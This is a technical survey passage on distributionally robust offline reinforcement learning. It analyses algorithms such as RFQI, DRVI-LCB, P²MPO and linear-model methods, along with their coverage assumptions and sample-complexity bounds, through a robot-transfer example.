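The second step tracks the error from round to round. The error of Q_K is at most γ times the error of Q_{K−1}, measured one step further along the robot's path, plus the errors of the latest round's two regressions. The regressions are accurate on average over the data, but the proof uses their average errors over the pairs that a policy visits. Switching from one average to the other multiplies the bound on these errors by √C.

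The third step bounds the error of the cap function. The dual is a maximum over η, so any fixed g gives a value at or below the true worst case at every state-action pair. The errors therefore all have the same sign, and their average size equals the amount by which the expected dual loss of g exceeds the minimum. Standard results for minimising an average loss then give a bound that falls as 1/√N. This argument assumes that g is fixed and evaluated on fresh data. When g has adapted to individual records, the targets computed from those records are too high, as in the example above. The bound depends on the size of G to account for this.

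The fourth step does the same for the least-squares fit of Q. Each round computes its targets from the same logged data that produced the previous Q-function and the cap. The proof therefore bounds the error for all f in F and all g in G simultaneously, which is why the logarithm of |F||G| appears.

The bound in the printed theorem leaves out the factor of 2 from the first step of the proof, which should multiply all three terms, and the sampling error of the cap function, which belongs in the third. Restoring both makes the last constant roughly three times as large, but doesn't change how the bound depends on N, ρ or γ.

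A second mismatch matters more for choosing function classes. The regression in step 3 of the algorithm targets T_g f, the update computed with the fitted cap, which differs from Tf whenever the cap is imperfect. The proof therefore requires F to approximate T_g f for every g in G, but the completeness assumption covers only T. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar state the stronger condition in their 2024 successor to the paper. Under this condition, enlarging G makes dual realisability easier to satisfy but completeness harder. Completeness was already a strong assumption, since common function classes are not closed under robust Bellman operators, as Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) observe in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*.

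The proof also applies the coverage bound to the states visited at each time step, but the assumption bounds only a discounted average across steps, which gives late steps very little weight. Assuming the bound at every step, for policies that may change over time, would close this gap.

### Is coverage under the nominal dynamics enough?

The coverage assumption looks too weak. A policy's worst-case return depends on the states and actions it visits under the worst-case dynamics, but the assumption concerns only those it visits under the nominal dynamics. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats the change of dynamics as a separate source of mismatch between data and policy. It requires the data to also cover what the best robust policy visits under perturbed dynamics. Panaganti, Wierman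 and Mazumdar's theorem for general divergences has a similar requirement, but for every policy.

Nominal coverage is still enough for total variation with a fail state. The worst-case dynamics move probability ρ from the best next states to the fail state, so no other next state becomes more likely. At each step, the robot is therefore no more likely to be in any given state other than the fail state than it would be under the nominal dynamics. Data that cover the states visited under the nominal dynamics also cover those visited under the worst-case dynamics, except the fail state, which needs no data because its value is known to be 0.

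The same fact appears in the proof as an inequality. For two value functions V₁ and V₂, the worst-case expectations differ by at most the nominal expectation of |V₁ − V₂|, which can be controlled using the data. Without a fail state, there would be an extra term, ρ times the difference between the lowest values of V₁ and V₂. This term depends on errors at individual states that may not appear in the data, so a small average error over the data does not bound it.

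The argument fails for KL because the adversary can make bad outcomes more likely. If it doubles the chance of a stumble at each of ten successive steps, a run of ten stumbles becomes 1,024 times as likely. A log can represent the nominal visits well and still contain almost no such runs. The later papers' stronger assumption is therefore not evidence that RFQI's assumption is wrong. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar themselves return to nominal coverage when they specialise their theorem to total variation.

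The assumption is demanding because it covers every policy, including terrible ones. If the log contains no lunges, C is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The analysed algorithm has no pessimism penalty, and a larger radius does not supply one, because both the Q-function and the cap are extrapolations at an unlogged lunge. Blanchet and colleagues need coverage for just one policy, but under many dynamics, so neither assumption implies the other.

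### The implemented version

For their experiments, Panaganti and colleagues built RFQI on batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), a deep offline method that restricts the policy to actions resembling those in the log. A robot's torques are continuous, so a program cannot list every action to find the best one. BCQ trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate actions like the logged ones for a given state. It samples several candidate actions from this network, and a second network adjusts each within a fixed limit.

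Two Q-networks score the candidates. The value of a candidate is 0.75 times the lower score plus 0.25 times the higher one, and the value of the next state is the highest candidate value. A separate dual network represents g. For each of 500,000 batches of 1,000 transitions, the program updates the dual network on the loss from step 1, computes the robust targets and updates the Q-networks towards them. The scores in the targets come from slowly changing copies of the Q-networks, which keeps the targets from shifting abruptly. The non-robust baseline uses the same architecture without the dual network and the robust target, so comparing the two isolates the effect of those changes fairly well.

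The program differs most from the analysed algorithm in restricting actions. Theorem 1 takes the maximum over all actions, which requires assuming coverage of every policy. The program mostly avoids unlogged actions, and the 0.75 weight on the lower score reduces its estimates further. Both are precautions against scarce data that the theorem doesn't include. If the implemented policy does well on an altered robot, they may be part of the reason, although the baseline uses them too.

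The theorem also assumes that each round finds the best cap function and then the best Q-function on the whole log, but the program makes small updates on one batch at a time, so g is fitted to a V_k that keeps changing. The printed procedure does not hold the value of a fallen robot at 0 or keep g within its range. The dual network has two layers of 64 units, while the Q-networks have layers of 400 and 300, and its smaller size probably helps to stop g from fitting individual records.

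The data were collected by running policies, so successive transitions are correlated. For two of the three kinds of dataset, the logging policy took random actions 30% of the time to widen coverage. The theorem takes the radius ρ as given. For the experiments, Panaganti and colleagues searched values from 0.2 to 0.6 and found 0.5 best for CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), and 0.3 best for the two-legged Half-Cheetah. In most of their perturbation tests, the robust version kept more of its reward than the baseline did.

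### Penalties instead of a radius, and some new data

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar extended the method to other divergences by replacing the radius with a penalty λ per unit of divergence. Their offline algorithm, robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration (RPQ), runs the same two regressions per round, with a different dual loss for each divergence. Its bound has the same structure as RFQI's, including the cube of the effective horizon, but a constant that depends on the divergence and λ replaces 16/ρ. For KL, this constant contains exp(1/(λ(1 − γ))). With an effective horizon of 100, the exponential is about 2.7 at λ = 100 and about 22,000 at λ = 10, so the guarantee weakens very quickly as the penalty on the adversary shrinks.

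The coverage condition for RPQ includes all dynamics whose divergence from the nominal dynamics is at most 1/(λ(1 − γ)) at every state-action pair. Beyond that limit, the adversary's penalty for changing the dynamics would exceed the largest possible return.

For total variation, the algorithm for the penalised problem does not need to fit the dual function g. The dual loss for one record, (g − V)₊ − g, never increases as g grows, so the largest allowed value, g = λ, is optimal at every state-action pair. The robust update just caps next-state values at λ, because moving probability to the fail state lowers the penalised objective only where the drop in value exceeds the penalty λ. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar relate the two formulations by λ = 1/ρ, which makes the error bounds match but not the updates. For example, if being upright has value 10 and a fall has value 0 and probability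 0.1, a penalty of λ = 10 leaves the expected value at 9, whereas a radius of ρ = 0.1 lowers it to 8.

Their second algorithm, HyTQ, uses this total-variation penalty but also collects new data. In each iteration it runs the current policy on the nominal system, adds the transitions to the log and refits the caps and Q-functions backwards from the last time step. The new data show what the current policy does, including any mistakes caused by its overestimates, so the old log only has to cover the best robust policy instead of every policy. However, the theorem assumes that the nominal system has a low-dimensional ("bilinear") structure. The engineers could use HyTQ only if the first robot were still available for experiments.

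### The fitted cap in online learning

More recent papers use the fitted dual function in fully online learning, where the learner starts with no logged data. RFL-φ, the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, interacts with the nominal system and uses the error of the dual fit to decide which value functions are still plausible, then acts on an optimistic one. The dual function therefore influences which data the learner collects next, whereas in RFQI the data are fixed. The guarantee for RFL-φ depends on the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension, which measures how hard the robust Bellman errors are to learn, instead of on coverage. Total variation still requires an assumption similar to the fail-state assumption.

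*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026) applies the approach to two players with opposed interests. It keeps the ambiguity set as a ball, so it fits two dual functions instead of one. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) covers several agents with general function classes. Its proof measures errors along the paths the agents would follow under the worst-case dynamics, whereas RFQI's proof could use the nominal dynamics.

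## Robust planning from an estimated model with a penalty for scarce data

Robust fitted Q-iteration has a guarantee only if the log covers every policy, even one that lunges in every posture. In ordinary offline learning, with a pessimism penalty, the log needs to cover only one good policy. Shi and Chi applied this penalty to the robust problem in DRVI-LCB (distributionally robust value iteration with lower confidence bounds), which they posted in 2022 and published in a journal in 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first robust offline algorithm with a guarantee for logs that cover only part of the state-action space.

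DRVI-LCB is a model-based method that estimates the nominal dynamics, then plans against the worst case around that estimate. It assumes S states and A actions, few enough for a table with one entry per state-action pair. For a robot, this means sorting postures into a grid of cells and allowing a handful of motor commands. The same pair then recurs many times in the log, so the KL dual can average over all of that pair's recorded next states. The bias from having only one next state per pair shrinks as records accumulate.

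### DRVI-LCB step by step

The discounted version takes N independent transitions, the radius ρ of a KL ambiguity set and an acceptable failure probability δ.

1. For each pair (s, a), count its records, n(s, a), and the share of them that led to each next state s′. These shares are the estimated dynamics P̂(s′ | s, a).
2. For each pair, compute a penalty b(s, a) from the counts.
3. Start from Q = 0. In each round, set V(s) to the highest Q(s, a) over actions and update every pair by Q(s, a) = max{ r(s, a) + γ · W(s, a) − b(s, a), 0 }, where W(s, a) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ · log Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λρ }.
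4. After the last round, choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

W is the KL dual with the estimated dynamics in place of the nominal ones. The penalty does not depend on Q, so the update remains a contraction with factor γ. The estimates rise from 0 towards the solution, and after m rounds the gap is at most γᵐ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, values can be as large as 100, and the gap after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.004.

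As in the ordinary pessimistic update, the penalty should bring the value of a pair missing from the data to 0. But the printed algorithm fills the estimated dynamics of such a pair with zeros, and the logarithm of zero makes W infinite, so a program should set the pair's value to 0 directly.

Shi and Chi also give a version for tasks that last exactly H steps, with dynamics that may differ from step to step. It keeps separate counts for each step and works backwards from the last one. The log consists of K whole episodes, and transitions from the same episode are not independent, so the algorithm splits the episodes into two halves. Counts from one half determine how many transitions to draw at random from the other, so the number drawn does not depend on where those transitions led. This discards a good deal of data. With 100 states, 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the procedure throws away all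 records of a state at a given step unless the counting half contains more than about 1,200 visits to that state at that step.

### Why the ordinary penalty is too small

Suppose a robot either stays upright after a step, which is worth 10, or falls, which is worth 0, and the true chance of a fall is 0.001. A log with 1,000 records of the step has a 37% chance of containing no falls, a 37% chance of containing one and an 18% chance of containing two. The estimated values in these three cases are as follows.

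| Falls in the log | Expected value | Worst case, TV, ρ = 0.1 | Worst case, chi-square, ρ = 1 | Worst case, KL, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 9.99 | 8.99 | 9.67 | 8.73 |
| 2 | 9.98 | 8.98 | 9.53 | 8.53 |

The row with one fall has the correct values. If the log contains no falls, the expected value is too high by 0.01, but the KL worst case is too high by 1.27.

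An ordinary penalty has to cover only the error of an average, because the expected next value is linear in the dynamics. A standard 95% bound for 1,000 records and a range of 10 is about 0.39, which is far more than the error of 0.01 but far less than 1.27. The robust value is non-linear in the estimated dynamics, and a small error in a rare probability can change it greatly.

The form of the KL dual shows how large the penalty has to be. The best λ is at most the range of values divided by ρ, or 1/(ρ(1 − γ)). This is because W is never negative, while the expression it maximises is at most the largest value minus λρ. An error in the sum inside the logarithm changes W by about λ times the relative error of the sum, which is no larger than the worst relative error of any single probability. A probability p estimated from n records has a relative error of about 1/√(pn), so the least likely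 next state dominates. Multiplying the two factors gives the main term of Shi and Chi's penalty:

b(s, a) ≈ c/(ρ(1 − γ)) · √( L / (P̂_min(s, a) · n(s, a)) ).

Here P̂_min(s, a) is the smallest positive estimated probability at the pair, c is an unspecified constant and L is a logarithmic factor. The algorithm caps this term at the effective horizon and adds small corrections that vanish as N grows.

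The product P̂_min(s, a) · n(s, a) is the number of times the rarest logged next state appears. A step with 10,000 records, one of which ended in an odd posture, therefore gets the same penalty as a step with a single record. With a million transitions, 100 states, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, L is about 54. Even with c = 1, at ρ = 0.1 the rarest next state has to appear about 5,400 times before the penalty falls below its cap. Using the algorithm on a real log would require a much smaller c than the proof allows. Shi and Chi's experiments used a coin-flipping game, and the penalty helped most when samples were few.

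### What the log has to cover

To measure coverage, let d_P(s, a) be the discounted frequency with which the best robust policy visits a pair under dynamics P, and d_log(s, a) the pair's frequency in the data. Shi and Chi define the robust single-policy clipped concentrability coefficient as

C_rob = max over s, a and all P in the ambiguity set of min{ d_P(s, a), 1/S } / d_log(s, a).

C_rob involves a single policy but all the dynamics in the set, because an adversary can steer the robot into postures that are rare in the log. The clipping at 1/S limits the effect of state-action pairs that the policy visits very often. If the data are spread evenly over all pairs, C_rob is at most A. Its smallest possible value is 1/S, which occurs, for example, when the policy visits only one pair and the log contains only that pair.

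Clipping also limits how much a KL adversary can worsen coverage, because the frequency in the numerator cannot exceed 1/S however likely the adversary makes a run of stumbles. The adversary cannot add next states, so C_rob is finite at every radius if the log covers every pair that the best robust policy visits on the recorded robot. The engineers cannot check this condition in advance because they do not know the best robust policy.

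The guarantee also depends on P*_min, the smallest positive probability of any next state when the best robust policy acts under the nominal dynamics. It is the population counterpart of P̂_min, restricted to the actions that policy takes. This dependence makes the theory awkward to apply to robots, because halving the width of the grid cells in each of ten dimensions spreads the same probability over up to 1,024 times as many cells, so P*_min falls steeply while S rises.

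### Upper and lower bounds

With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case return of the DRVI-LCB policy in the discounted setting falls short of the best by at most a constant times

1/(ρ(1 − γ)²) · √( S · C_rob / (P*_min · N) ),

up to a logarithmic factor. Setting this equal to ε and solving for N gives the sufficient sample size in the table below. The table also has lower bounds, which apply to every algorithm. For each one, Shi and Chi construct a family of problems and show that any algorithm with fewer samples misses by more than ε on at least one of them, with probability at least 1/8. For tasks with H steps, the sample size is the total number of transitions, KH. The entries leave out constants and logarithms.

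| | Discounted | H steps |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for DRVI-LCB, any ρ | S·C_rob / (P*_min · ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) | S·C_rob·H⁵ / (P*_min · ρ²ε²) |
| Necessary, ρ at most (1 − γ)/20 or 1/(20H) | S·C_rob / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | S·C_rob·H⁴ / ε² |
| Necessary, ρ about log(1/P*_min) | S·C_rob / (P*_min · ρ²(1 − γ)²ε²) | S·C_rob·H³ / (P*_min · ρ²ε²) |

The extra power of H comes from having separate dynamics to learn at every step.

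The upper bounds also require a minimum log size that does not depend on ε. In the discounted case it is roughly 1/(d_min · P_log), where d_min is the frequency of the rarest logged pair and P_log is the smallest positive transition probability at any logged pair. If the rarest pair makes up one record in 10,000 and has a possible next state with probability 0.001, the minimum is roughly ten million transitions, times a logarithm. The first row of the falls table shows why this minimum is needed. When a log contains no falls, P̂_min does not reflect them either, so the penalty does not rise to account for them. The minimum makes the log large enough to contain the rare outcomes. It depends on every logged pair, including those the final policy never uses, so a few exploratory lunges in the data raise it.

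For large radii, the upper and lower bounds depend on S, C_rob, P*_min, ρ and ε in the same way, but differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in the discounted setting, or H² in the finite-horizon setting. Shi and Chi call this near-optimal, but the lower bound holds only for radii between log(1/P*_min) − 6 and log(1/P*_min) − 5, where the adversary is close to being able to force the least likely next state. The discounted theorem also requires an effective horizon of at least 2e⁸, or about 6,000, so the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is at least about 36 million.

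The bounds agree less well when the radius ρ is small. The upper bound goes to infinity as ρ approaches 0, even though the problem then becomes ordinary offline learning, which is learnable. The divergence probably comes from the analysis. Shi and Chi mention a 2023 result by Wang, Si, Blanchet and Zhou for KL sets with data from a simulator. Its sample size stops depending on ρ once ρ is small enough, but its dependence on 1/P*_min is worse.

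Most radii that an engineer might choose fall between the two ranges, where Shi and Chi prove no lower bound. For example, with 100 states, C_rob = 3, P*_min = 0.01, γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and a target error of 1 on a scale of 100, DRVI-LCB's bound is 3 × 10¹⁴ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ordinary offline learning with the same coverage needs about 3 × 10⁸. These bounds don't show how much of the millionfold difference robustness actually requires.

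The bound was still a large advance on what came before. Zhou and colleagues (2021), Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) and Yang and colleagues (2022) had all analysed KL ambiguity sets under full coverage, with data on every state-action pair. DRVI-LCB's bound applies to that easier case too, with A in place of C_rob. Shi and Chi compare the four, with P_min as the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal dynamics:

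| Analysis | Sufficient transitions, full coverage |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | S²A · exp(O(1/(1 − γ))) / (ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S²A · exp(O(1/(1 − γ))) / (ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Yang and colleagues | S²A / (P_min² · ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Shi and Chi | SA / (P*_min · ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

At an effective horizon of 100, the exponential is about 10⁴³ if the constant in its exponent is 1. Factors like this arise when a proof bounds exp(−V/λ) by its smallest possible value.

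Shi and Chi removed one factor of S by using leave-one-out analysis. The value function V comes from the same data as the estimated dynamics, so the errors in the two are related. A proof can handle this by bounding the error for every possible V at once, but a function on S states has S free values, and allowing for all of them introduces a factor of S. For each state, leave-one-out analysis instead compares V with the value function of an auxiliary problem that does not use that state's records. The auxiliary function is independent of those records and close to V, so an ordinary bound for one fixed function is enough.

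### Does robustness cost more data?

The sample requirements of the robust and ordinary problems are easier to compare when data are plentiful everywhere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, assume a simulator of the nominal dynamics that can generate any number of next states for any state-action pair. They draw the same number of samples for every pair, so their algorithm can run robust value iteration on the estimated dynamics without a penalty for scarce data. They compare against the ordinary problem, which needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples.

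For total variation they prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithms, for nearly all radii and small enough ε:

SA / ( (1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, ρ} · ε² ).

The robust problem needs as many samples as the ordinary one when ρ is below 1 − γ, and fewer when ρ is above it. For example, with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, it needs one twentieth as many.

Robustness can reduce the amount of data needed because the adversary makes the states' values more alike. Wherever the robot is, the adversary can send it to the worst state with probability ρ at the next step, so a good starting position soon loses its advantage. Even without a fail state, the robust values of any two states therefore differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)), which is also the limit that a fail state puts on the robust values themselves. This is about 4.8 in this example, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. The smaller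 spread means less noise in each estimate. Liu, Wang and Xu call this "range shrinkage" in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and use it to improve bounds for learners that collect their own data.

Whether the robust problem needs less data than the ordinary one depends on how one measures error. Shi and colleagues hold ε fixed in units of reward, but an error of 1 is large in the robust problem, where values differ by at most 4.8, and small in the ordinary one, where they can differ by 100. If both problems instead have to reach an error of, say, 5% of the largest possible spread, the same formulas imply that the robust problem needs about 20 times as much data. The first comparison is more relevant to engineers who care about lost reward. The second is more relevant if they need to tell good actions from bad ones and the gaps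 between actions shrink along with the spread.

For chi-square sets, by contrast, SA(1 + ρ)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples suffice. Shi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound near ρ = 1, so the robust problem there needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as the ordinary one, or 100 times as much at γ = 0.99. As the radius ρ grows, the lower bound dips below the ordinary requirement, which leaves open which problem needs more data, but it then rises and exceeds that requirement once ρ is above about 1/(1 − γ)³.

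The falls table shows why the choice of distance matters so much. A total-variation adversary moves 0.1 of the probability whether the log contains no falls, one or two, so an error in the estimated chance of a fall carries over to the worst case at the same size. A chi-square adversary multiplies the probabilities already in the estimate and lowers the value by √(ρ · variance). The variance comes almost entirely from the rare falls, so the worst case depends on a quantity that is very hard to estimate from 1,000 records. KL has the same weakness. In the range where Shi and Chi's large-radius lower bound applies, the bound exceeds the ordinary requirement by a factor of (1 − γ)/(P*_min · ρ²), which is about 60 with an effective horizon of 10,000 and P*_min = 10⁻⁸.

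These results assume data on every state-action pair. Learning under total variation is easy with a simulator partly because the simulator can be run even from the worst state, so that state's value is known and no fail state is necessary. Shi and colleagues extend their bounds to logs, but only to those in which every pair appears with at least some minimum frequency, which excludes a log with no lunges. The inverse of that minimum frequency replaces SA in the formulas.

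### An ambiguity set in place of the penalty

Iyengar's original ambiguity sets were confidence regions for estimated probabilities. In 2023, two groups returned to that idea to solve the ordinary offline problem, in which the dynamics stay the same.

Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a total-variation set around the estimated dynamics at each pair, with radius

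min{ 1, √( S · log(SA/δ) / (8 · n(s, a)) ) }.

With 100 states, three actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is 1 for a pair with 100 records, about 0.10 for one with 10,000 and about 0.01 for one with a million. An adversary with radius 1 can choose any distribution over next states, so the lunge is worth no more than its reward plus the discounted value of the worst state. With high probability the true dynamics lie inside all these sets, so a policy's worst-case return is a lower bound on its true return. Robust value iteration is therefore pessimistic without a separate penalty. It needs about S²C/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) transitions, where C is the ordinary clipped coefficient for a single policy.

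The S² appears because the set has to contain the entire next-state distribution. Estimating a distribution over S outcomes to a given total-variation accuracy takes about S times as much data as estimating one average. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, independently developed a similar algorithm for all four common distances and obtained the same rate. They also found that an early version of Wang, Xiong and Zou's analysis applied an inequality for single averages to whole distributions, which made its bound look better by a factor of S, and the later version has the S².

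A low enough worst-case value is sufficient for pessimism, even if the set does not contain the true dynamics. Wang, Xiong and Zou use this to replace the total-variation set with a smaller chi-square set, whose radius is a logarithmic factor divided by n(s, a), with no factor of S. The worst case then subtracts √(radius · variance) from the mean, which is a good form of penalty for the error of a single average. For small ε, the amount of data required falls to about SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), the best possible rate for ordinary offline learning.

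That rate applies only to large logs, because the theorem requires at least about 1/((1 − γ) · SC · μ²) transitions, where μ is the frequency of the rarest pair in the data. If that pair makes up one record in a million, SC is 100 and γ is 0.99, the minimum is about 10¹² transitions, and in that case the improved rate may never matter in practice.

Both algorithms keep the sets rectangular by giving each pair its own radius, so the search for the best policy against the adversary takes polynomial time. In 2021, Uehara and Sun had proposed a set that instead bounds the average squared error of the dynamics over the whole log. This seems a natural way to describe estimation error, but it links the adversary's choices at different pairs. Finding the best policy can then be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance in a reasonable time.

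These sets shrink as the log grows, so they would not help with the second robot. A single set can cover both scarce data and changed dynamics if its radius has a fixed part as well as one that shrinks with more data. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the two parts can simply be added. If the estimate is within r of the first robot's dynamics, and the second robot's dynamics are within ρ of the first's, then the second robot's dynamics are within ρ + r of the estimate. With ρ = 0.2 and the radii above, the combined radius is about 0.30 after 10,000 records and 0.21 after a million, and it approaches 0.2 as more data are added. Adding the radii does not work for KL and chi-square, which do not obey the triangle inequality.

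Wang, Sun and Zou (2024), in *A Unified Principle of Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, construct a single set of this kind for each of the three distances. They prove near-optimal guarantees for the return in the changed environment. These guarantees match or improve on earlier results for total variation and KL, and are the first for chi-square. Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, use a similar "double-pessimism" principle without estimating a model, aiming to make it practical in larger environments.

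## Guarantees for large state spaces with incomplete data

The penalty in Shi and Chi's DRVI-LCB depends on how often each state-action pair appears in the log. If a robot's state consists of ten numbers, its joint angles and speeds, then dividing each into ten intervals gives a table with 10¹⁰ cells. A log of a million transitions leaves at least 99.99% of them empty, and the algorithm gives every empty cell a value of zero. The sample-size bound depends on the rarest next state and the rarest logged pair, which Blanchet and colleagues point out becomes a problem when there are infinitely many states.

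In a large state space, a learner cannot rely on counts for each state and action, so it needs another way to infer from 500 brisk steps in one posture what a brisk step would do in a posture that nobody logged. Robust fitted Q-iteration uses regression for this, but its theorem requires a log that covers every policy. A different construction is needed to require only that the log cover one good policy.

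### Double pessimism

Blanchet and colleagues start from a class of candidate dynamics that contains the nominal ones. Their algorithm, P²MPO (doubly pessimistic model-based policy optimisation), has four steps:

1. For each time step, find the candidate that makes the logged next states most likely.
2. Keep every candidate whose next-state distributions are close to that one's on the logged pairs. The tolerance on the average squared distance shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of logged episodes. The surviving candidates form a confidence region.
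3. Score each policy π by J(π) = min over P in the region of [ min over P′ in the ambiguity set around P of (expected return of π under P′) ].
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The outer minimum accounts for scarce data, and the inner one accounts for changed dynamics. If the log contains no lunges and the class allows a lunge to end in a fall regardless of what happens after other steps, candidates in which lunges end in falls remain after step 2, and the lunge scores badly. If the class links the outcomes of lunges to those of brisk steps, the brisk-step records can rule those candidates out. The engineers' choice of class therefore determines how much they can infer from the data about unlogged steps.

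The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let W(π) be the true worst-case return of π, π* the best robust policy and π̂ the policy that P²MPO chooses. With high probability the region contains the nominal dynamics, so J(π) ≤ W(π) for every policy. Because π̂ has the highest score,

W(π*) − W(π̂) ≤ W(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ W(π*) − J(π*).

The last expression involves only π*, so a badly evaluated rival can do no harm unless its score is too high, and with high probability no score is. For total-variation sets and episodes of H steps, Blanchet and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times

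√C · H² · √( log(H·M/δ) / n ),

where C measures coverage, δ is the failure probability and M is the number of candidates. For an infinite class, M is a bracketing number, roughly the number of candidates that differ noticeably at a fine resolution. The logarithm of M takes the place of the number of states. For a billion candidates it is about 21. For unrestricted tables with 100 states and three actions, it is about 830,000 at n = 1,000,000.

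Structure in the dynamics can make the class small. In a factored model, the state has several components, and each one's next value depends on only a few others. With ten components of ten values each, where each component depends on two, the bound involves a sum of about 10,000 terms, although there are 10¹⁰ states. Blanchet and colleagues also cover kernel models and two-layer neural networks. Their network result requires a width of at least n⁴ times the input dimension, where n is the number of episodes. For 1,000 episodes, that is 10¹² hidden units per input, so the result has little bearing on networks used in practice.

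### Robust partial coverage

The coverage coefficient in the bound is

C = max over time steps and all P in the ambiguity set of E_log[ ( d_P(s, a) / d_log(s, a) )² ],

where d_P is the frequency with which π* visits a pair at that time step under dynamics P, and d_log is the pair's frequency in the data. Robust partial coverage means that C is finite. Like Shi and Chi's coefficient, it involves one policy and every dynamics in the set, but it averages the squared ratio instead of taking the largest ratio. Suppose an off-balance posture makes up 0.01% of the log and π* spends 1% of its time there. The largest ratio is 100, but C is only about 2. If the adversary can raise the 1% to 10%, C rises to about 101.

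Taken literally, the condition fails in continuous state spaces. With a KL radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 0.36% of the probability into a set of states that nominally has probability 10⁻¹². If the data match the nominal visits, this shift alone makes C about 13 million, and C grows without limit as the set's nominal probability shrinks. A total-variation adversary can put probability ρ on one exact posture. The proof needs a weaker condition, because it uses coverage only under dynamics that are worst for some value function computed from the region. For KL, these dynamics are exponential tilts of the nominal distribution, which keep the ratios bounded at each step. For total variation, the worst case puts probability on the lowest-valued states, so the theorem would need something like a fail state of known value.

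Step 4 of the algorithm has no efficient general implementation. Like Uehara and Sun's set, the confidence region limits an average error over the whole log, so the outer minimum doesn't split into separate problems. Zhang and colleagues list the computation as NP-hard. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that the algorithm relies on strong oracles, which are subroutines that the theory assumes but nobody knows how to write. P²MPO shows that incomplete data can be enough in a large state space, but it doesn't give the engineers a method they can implement.

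### Linear models

Ma and colleagues proposed a more tractable model in 2022. It assumes that every next-state distribution is a blend of d unknown distributions μ₁, …, μ_d, called factors here:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) · μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) · μ_d(s′).

The designer supplies the weights φ, called features, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The reward is also linear in φ. With a d-rectangular ambiguity set, the adversary can change each factor separately, within distance ρ of its nominal version, but cannot change the weights. The adversary therefore makes d choices per time step instead of one for every state-action pair, and a change to one factor affects every transition that uses it. If each state-action pair has its own factor, this becomes the ordinary rectangular set.

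Suppose a step blends two factors equally. One always leads to a state worth 10, the other always leads to a state worth 2, and the worst state is worth 0. The step's nominal value is 6. Under a d-rectangular set with a total-variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case values of the factors are 9 and 1.8, so the step is worth 5.4. An ordinary rectangular set of the same radius gives 5, because the adversary can move the full 0.1 of probability from the better outcome to the worst state. The d-rectangular set is less conservative, but it still allows sudden jumps to the worst state. It also lets the factors change independently, whereas a heavier body would link their changes.

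The worst-case Q-function is linear in the features, so learning it reduces to regression. Two groups arrived at nearly the same method for total variation in March 2024. Liu and Xu call theirs DRPVI. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, call theirs DROP. Both work backwards from the last time step:

1. For a trial cap α, fit a ridge regression (least squares with a small charge for large coefficients) that predicts min(V(s′), α) from φ(s, a). The i-th coefficient estimates the capped mean under factor i.
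2. For each factor i, find the α that maximises that coefficient minus ρ · (α − V_min). The maximum is the factor's worst-case value.
3. Set Q(s, a) to the reward plus the blend of these worst-case values, minus a penalty, and clip it to the possible range of returns.
4. In each state, take the action with the highest Q.

This is the total-variation dual again, with one cap per factor instead of a fitted cap function, so one logged next state per state-action pair is still enough. The program needs only d one-dimensional searches per time step, however many states there are, and each regression has a closed form. Finding V_min would still require a search, which Liu and Xu avoid by assuming a fail state.

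### A penalty for each factor

Let Λ be the sum of φφᵀ over the logged pairs at one time step, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The ordinary penalty for linear models is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is small if the log contains many steps with similar features. DRPVI and DROP instead use a multiple of

Σ φᵢ(s, a) · √( (Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ ), summed over factors.

Each factor has its own cap and so its own regression, and an overestimate for one factor no longer cancels an underestimate for another.

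The difference matters most when the log is narrow. If the log contains 10,000 records, all of the equally blended step, the ordinary expression is 0.01 but the robust one is 0.71, and more records of that step would barely reduce the robust one. If the log instead contains 5,000 records of each factor on its own, the robust expression is 0.014.

The larger penalty reflects a real limit of the data. In a log of blended steps, half lead to a state worth 10 and half to a state worth 2. The two factors might be pure, as above, which gives a worst case of 5.4, or each might lead to either state with probability one half, which gives a worst case of 5. No amount of such data can distinguish these cases. A log full of the best policy's own steps, which would be ideal for ordinary offline learning, can therefore be inadequate in a linear robust model.

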